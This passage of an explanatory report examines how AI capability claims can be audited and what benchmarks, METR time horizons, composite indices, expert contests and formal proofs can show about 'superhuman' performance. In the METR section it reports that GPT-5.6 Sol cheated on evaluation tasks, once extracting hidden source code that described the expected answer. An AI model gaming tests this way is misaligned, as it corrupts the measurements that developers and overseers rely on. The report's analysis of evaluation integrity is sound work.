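The Illinois Act leaves duties under other laws in place, including the general American rules against deceiving consumers and investors. Those rules could help when a claim includes a specific number. Heron's maker would be taking a legal risk if it advertised the 91% without mentioning the other five runs, because a customer might buy Heron based on that figure. An undefined claim like "AGI has arrived" would be much harder to prove false. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has some reason to make vague claims, even though testers need precise ones.

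Such rules also tend to work late, because somebody usually has to suspect a problem and then investigate or sue before the company has to open its records. An auditor would see those records routinely, possibly before the announcement.

### Too few auditors, too much paperwork, too much money

One practical objection to compulsory audits is that few people are qualified to do them, and many of those who are have worked for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists work as subcontractors under a lead auditor who holds no shares in the company and takes responsibility for the whole report. Recent employees could do narrow technical jobs, with their interests disclosed.

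The shortage may get worse. Esposito and Zhang argue that a useful test question has to be about as hard as the best models can manage, so the experts who can write one become scarcer and more expensive as models improve. They also argue that private organisations will spend too little on good questions, because everyone can use the resulting scores and whoever pays gets only part of the benefit. This is a bigger problem for evaluators than for auditors. Counting Heron's runs and checking why four clerks are missing from the average takes patience and access, but it doesn't require writing questions that are hard for the model.

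A more worrying objection is that audits can become box-ticking. An auditor can confirm that a company has a policy, a committee and a signed form for every release without learning whether anybody acts on them. Brundage and colleagues accept that financial auditing has suffered from this, and they want auditors to be free to choose their own methods and follow up anything that looks odd. The Illinois Act allows auditors to work that way, but it also allows them to read the framework, find the matching documents and sign. The published reports should include the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, so from 2028 outsiders will have some evidence of which kind of auditor companies are hiring.

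The cost to small firms matters less under these laws because California's scheme is voluntary and the Illinois audit applies only above $500 million in revenue. The top estimate for a level 1 audit, $600,000, is 0.12% of that. A small developer that wants people to believe one claim could pay an auditor to check only the runs, the human data and the wording of a single announcement, rather than the whole company.

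## What one headline score can show about superhuman performance

An auditor could confirm every number behind Heron's 91% and still not know whether to call Heron superhuman, because the word can mean better than the average person, the median expert, or the best person, or beyond anything a person has done. A single score rarely shows which of these levels a system has reached, and some scores can't show it at all.

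### Four meanings of "superhuman"

| Meaning | Evidence it needs | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average person | A varied sample of adults on the same tasks | Leaving out the people who gave up |
| Better than the median expert | Several experts working in their own field | Testing experts without their usual tools |
| Better than the best person | The strongest people in the field, with enough attempts to rule out luck | Treating the best of three volunteers as the best in the world |
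| Beyond anything a person has done | A result that others can check, and a search for earlier ones | Counting something nobody had tried to do |

According to its maker's figures, Heron beat the average ticket clerk but probably not the best clerks, so it might be superhuman in the first two senses but not the third.

A system can also satisfy the fourth meaning without the third. A doctoral student can prove a small theorem that no one had proved before without being the best mathematician alive. Such a result is impressive only if other people had tried hard to get it.

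### What an average hides about reliability

Most people would also expect a superhuman system to be dependable, but an average score shows little about that. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, was tested on AA-AnalystAgent, in which a model uses real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions. OpenAI says the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

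The model's average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. A developer could truthfully announce only the average, and a customer who read "92.5%" wouldn't know that the model had missed more than a third of the questions at least once.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length here means the time skilled people need, not the time the model takes. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

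To measure the length of most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them as quickly as possible. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person four hours and another nine counts as a six-hour task. The model makes six attempts at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

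METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to 16. The curve is:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. METR (2026) also gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate p:

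horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The choice of p greatly affects the horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, β would be about 0.84, and the formula would give the values in the remaining rows below.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
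| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | About 71 minutes |
| 95% | About 29 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The last three rows are therefore extrapolations, and the true figures could be quite different. Even so, a headline could say the same model can do two days' work or four minutes' work, and both figures would come from the same curve.

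The 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound, and a higher true value wouldn't necessarily mean better reliability. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would drop to less than a minute.

A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on GPT-5 for them.

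### Why long horizons are so uncertain

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its tasks include some the model can do and some it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

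The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, where they matter most. The January 2026 version of the test has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. The other 26 times are estimates. If people could do every task in half the listed time, the model's horizon would also be half as long, even though its results on the tasks were the same.

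Cheating made the problem much worse for GPT-5.6 Sol. On METR's standard harness, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
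| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks.

The usual rule seems best for a claim that Sol can do the work as instructed, since a person who stole the answers wouldn't get credit either. But it may underestimate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of these tasks legitimately if it hadn't found a shortcut. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

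### What a horizon doesn't show about people

A long horizon doesn't by itself show superhuman performance, because the measure doesn't compare how well people and models do. METR sets a task's length using only the times from successful human attempts, so the chart doesn't show how often people fail. A task nobody has ever completed has no measured human time, so the chart can't directly show the fourth kind of superhuman performance.

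In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human sample is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That makes them a sensible choice for a comparison with experts, but the sample is still small. The objection about realism is stronger. A program can mark the tasks, few of them penalize mistakes, and none involves working with other agents. METR agrees that the tasks are cleaner than real work and says models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

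METR also likens a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project can do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the project for years might do the same task in 20 minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, the company's agents succeeded without help at an estimated 46% of tasks from its researchers' work that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These averages obscure large differences between kinds of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

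Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real research, and that the gap is growing. He is right that nobody should read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. But OpenAI's figures come from different models and tasks, and its staff probably don't give agents a random selection of their work. METR's description of its measure also includes most of the warnings he thinks readers need.

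METR has since made its tests harder by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model could do well on METR's original chart and still be bad at both of these tasks.

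### Composite indices

A *composite index* combines many tests into one number, which makes it less dependent on the faults of any single test. The two best-known indices combine their tests differently.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. It is easy to understand, but the result depends on which tests the firm includes and how much each counts. At launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 61, behind Claude Fable 5.1. Four days later, on 7 September, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of the index, and the two models tied for first place with 53. Astra's lower score and the tie resulted from the change to the index, not from a change in the models' capabilities.

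The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) resembles item response theory applied to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Success on a hard benchmark raises a model's estimated ability more than success on an easy one. A model's estimate can shift as Epoch updates its data, even if the model hasn't changed. For example, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one.

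Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The 17-point gap is good evidence that Astra is the more capable model, but it doesn't show whether either model is superhuman. The scores compare models only with each other, because no point on the scale represents an average adult or an expert.

People also use these indices to measure the speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic's models had gained points since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic had made about two years of historical progress in one. That conclusion is reasonable if a point represents about the same amount of progress at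 every level of the index. If points near the top are easier to gain, perhaps because developers train for the newer benchmarks, the true acceleration is smaller. Readers can't fully check the rest of METR's argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Another composite, introduced in November in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), shows how easily a ranking can change. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that leaving out cybersecurity, biology and alignment moves Astra from third to first.

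The test's makers think safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in those three fields. If so, the shorter ranking is a better measure of the models' ability, because the full ranking partly measures what they are allowed to do. A company choosing a model for biology would still care about the full ranking.

Without a human baseline, the low scores can't show that people are better than the models. An expert in chip design might fail nearly all the legal tasks, and even specialists might struggle with tasks in their own field in the eight hours the models had.

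### Ceilings

A test can't measure improvement beyond its maximum score. A question that every leading system gets right no longer helps to tell them apart. Esposito and Zhang give the example of SuperGLUE, a language test on which models reached superhuman performance within 18 months of its introduction. Questions that every system gets wrong don't help to distinguish them either. In GDPx, for example, all the models scored zero in law.

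ARC-AGI-3 caps the score for each game at 100%. Suppose the median person who finishes a level needs 20 actions, the fastest tester needs 14, and 10 is the fewest possible. One AI system takes 17 actions and another takes 11. Both beat the median by enough to get the maximum score for the level, but only the second beat the fastest tester. Even a far more intelligent system couldn't finish in fewer than 10.

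A perfect score therefore doesn't show how far a system exceeds people. The action counts are more informative. With the more generous of its two harnesses, Astra averaged about half the baseline number of actions. But the baseline is the median finisher, so this is evidence for the first meaning of superhuman, not the third.

ARC Prize already has the data for a tougher comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two figures that ARC Prize records for each level, the fewest actions any tester needed on a first attempt and an estimate of the minimum for a player who already knows the rules. ARC Prize could publish how often Astra beat the first figure and how close it came to the second. Beating the most efficient of about ten members of the public wouldn't show that Astra is better than the best person in the world. To test that, ARC Prize would have to recruit people exceptionally good at unfamiliar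 puzzles.

ARC Prize doesn't treat a top score as proof of AGI, partly because the games are narrow. They have a fixed format and closed-ended goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which isn't true of work such as managing people.

The other reason is the purpose of the series, which is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people. Its designers look for something that is easy for people but hard for AI, and build a test of it. A top score shows that AI has closed that gap, but there may be others nobody has tested. ARC Prize is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

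This standard could become impossible to meet, because a determined critic can always look for one more gap. But if the search took years and each new gap was more obscure than the last, that would be good evidence of general ability.

### Direct contests with experts

One way to avoid the limit set by a test's maximum score is to have the system compete directly with people. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a 1997 match, and interpreting the result didn't require defining a perfect score for chess. Contests can also reach a limit, since a program that wins every game against people can't improve on that result. But two such programs can still play each other to show which is stronger.

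*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used contests to compare AI systems with two groups of experts in persuasion. The AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

Canvassers are well-chosen opponents because many of them ask for donations for a living. Donations are also hard to fake. A participant might claim to have changed her mind out of politeness, but she is less likely to give money away for that reason. Unlike a test score, money has no maximum, so the study could also estimate how large the AI's advantage was.

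The ratio alone can be misleading, though. "Nearly three times" could mean raising almost $3 to a canvasser's $1, or almost $300 to a canvasser's $100, and the second would matter far more to a charity. The debate result also has limits, because debate champions are experts at winning over judges under formal rules, and the best persuader of strangers might be a salesman who has never entered a competition. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI can beat experts at persuasion in the conditions it tested, but weaker evidence that it can beat the best persuader alive.

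A repeat of such a contest should hold both sides to the same rules on time and truthfulness, because a system that invents facts to win a donation may raise more money without being better at the canvasser's job.

### Expert review of AI research

Experts have to judge the quality of research because it has no opponent to beat and often no answer key. Ideally they judge it without knowing whether a person or a machine did the work.

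Kirgis and colleagues asked experts to judge AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers from them. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues checked one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

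The engineering is impressive, and the agents might have scored full marks on an automatic test that checked only whether the code ran. The authors' rejections show why a person also has to read the result.

But two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may judge an answer harshly if it differs from theirs. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so a rejection doesn't by itself show that an agent is worse than the average researcher. A direct comparison could give several human researchers the same questions, time and computing power as the agents, then have reviewers rank all the papers without knowing who wrote them. If an AI paper ranked first on each of 30 questions, that would be good evidence that the agents are better than those researchers.

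Newer models may also do better than the ones in this study. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, one of the five tasks was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. This kind of task works well for testing superhuman claims because there is a human record to beat and results can be timed without anyone judging the quality of the work. But it covers only research where everybody already agrees on what counts as success.

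### Results that people can check but haven't matched

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. It might take years to find the two large primes whose product is a particular 200-digit number, but anyone with a computer can check the answer almost instantly by multiplying them. So people can verify work that no person has managed to do, at least in fields like mathematics where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

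OpenAI's most ambitious claim of this kind is its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians know the equations for how fluids flow, but haven't been able to settle whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. If the proof is correct, it would be very strong evidence for the fourth meaning of superhuman, because so many excellent mathematicians have tried and failed.

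The proof came from an unreleased internal model, and OpenAI says that Astra helped translate it into a formal language that a computer can check. Such a check is convincing no matter who runs it, because the program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A wrong definition of "smooth" could turn a famous question into an easy one, and a proof of the easy one would still pass the check.

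On 10 September, AGI Society said the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. Full acceptance will take a long time in any case, because the Clay Institute normally waits for at least two years after publication, and for general acceptance among mathematicians, before awarding the prize.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include work on the Riemann zeta function and on a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Many come with proofs in Lean, the language used for FrontierMath Erdős, but OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

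The number 722 is also a headline score, and it combines results of very different value. Some of the manuscripts solve problems that people had worked on for decades, including many of the recently solved Erdős conjectures. Others may answer questions that hardly anyone had asked. The total also doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

If outside mathematicians checked a random sample of 50 of the manuscripts without formal proofs and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all such manuscripts had serious errors. For each paper, they should also record whether people had seriously tried to solve the problem before. A correct proof of something nobody had attempted would be much weaker evidence of superhuman performance than a solution to a problem that several specialists had tried and failed to solve.
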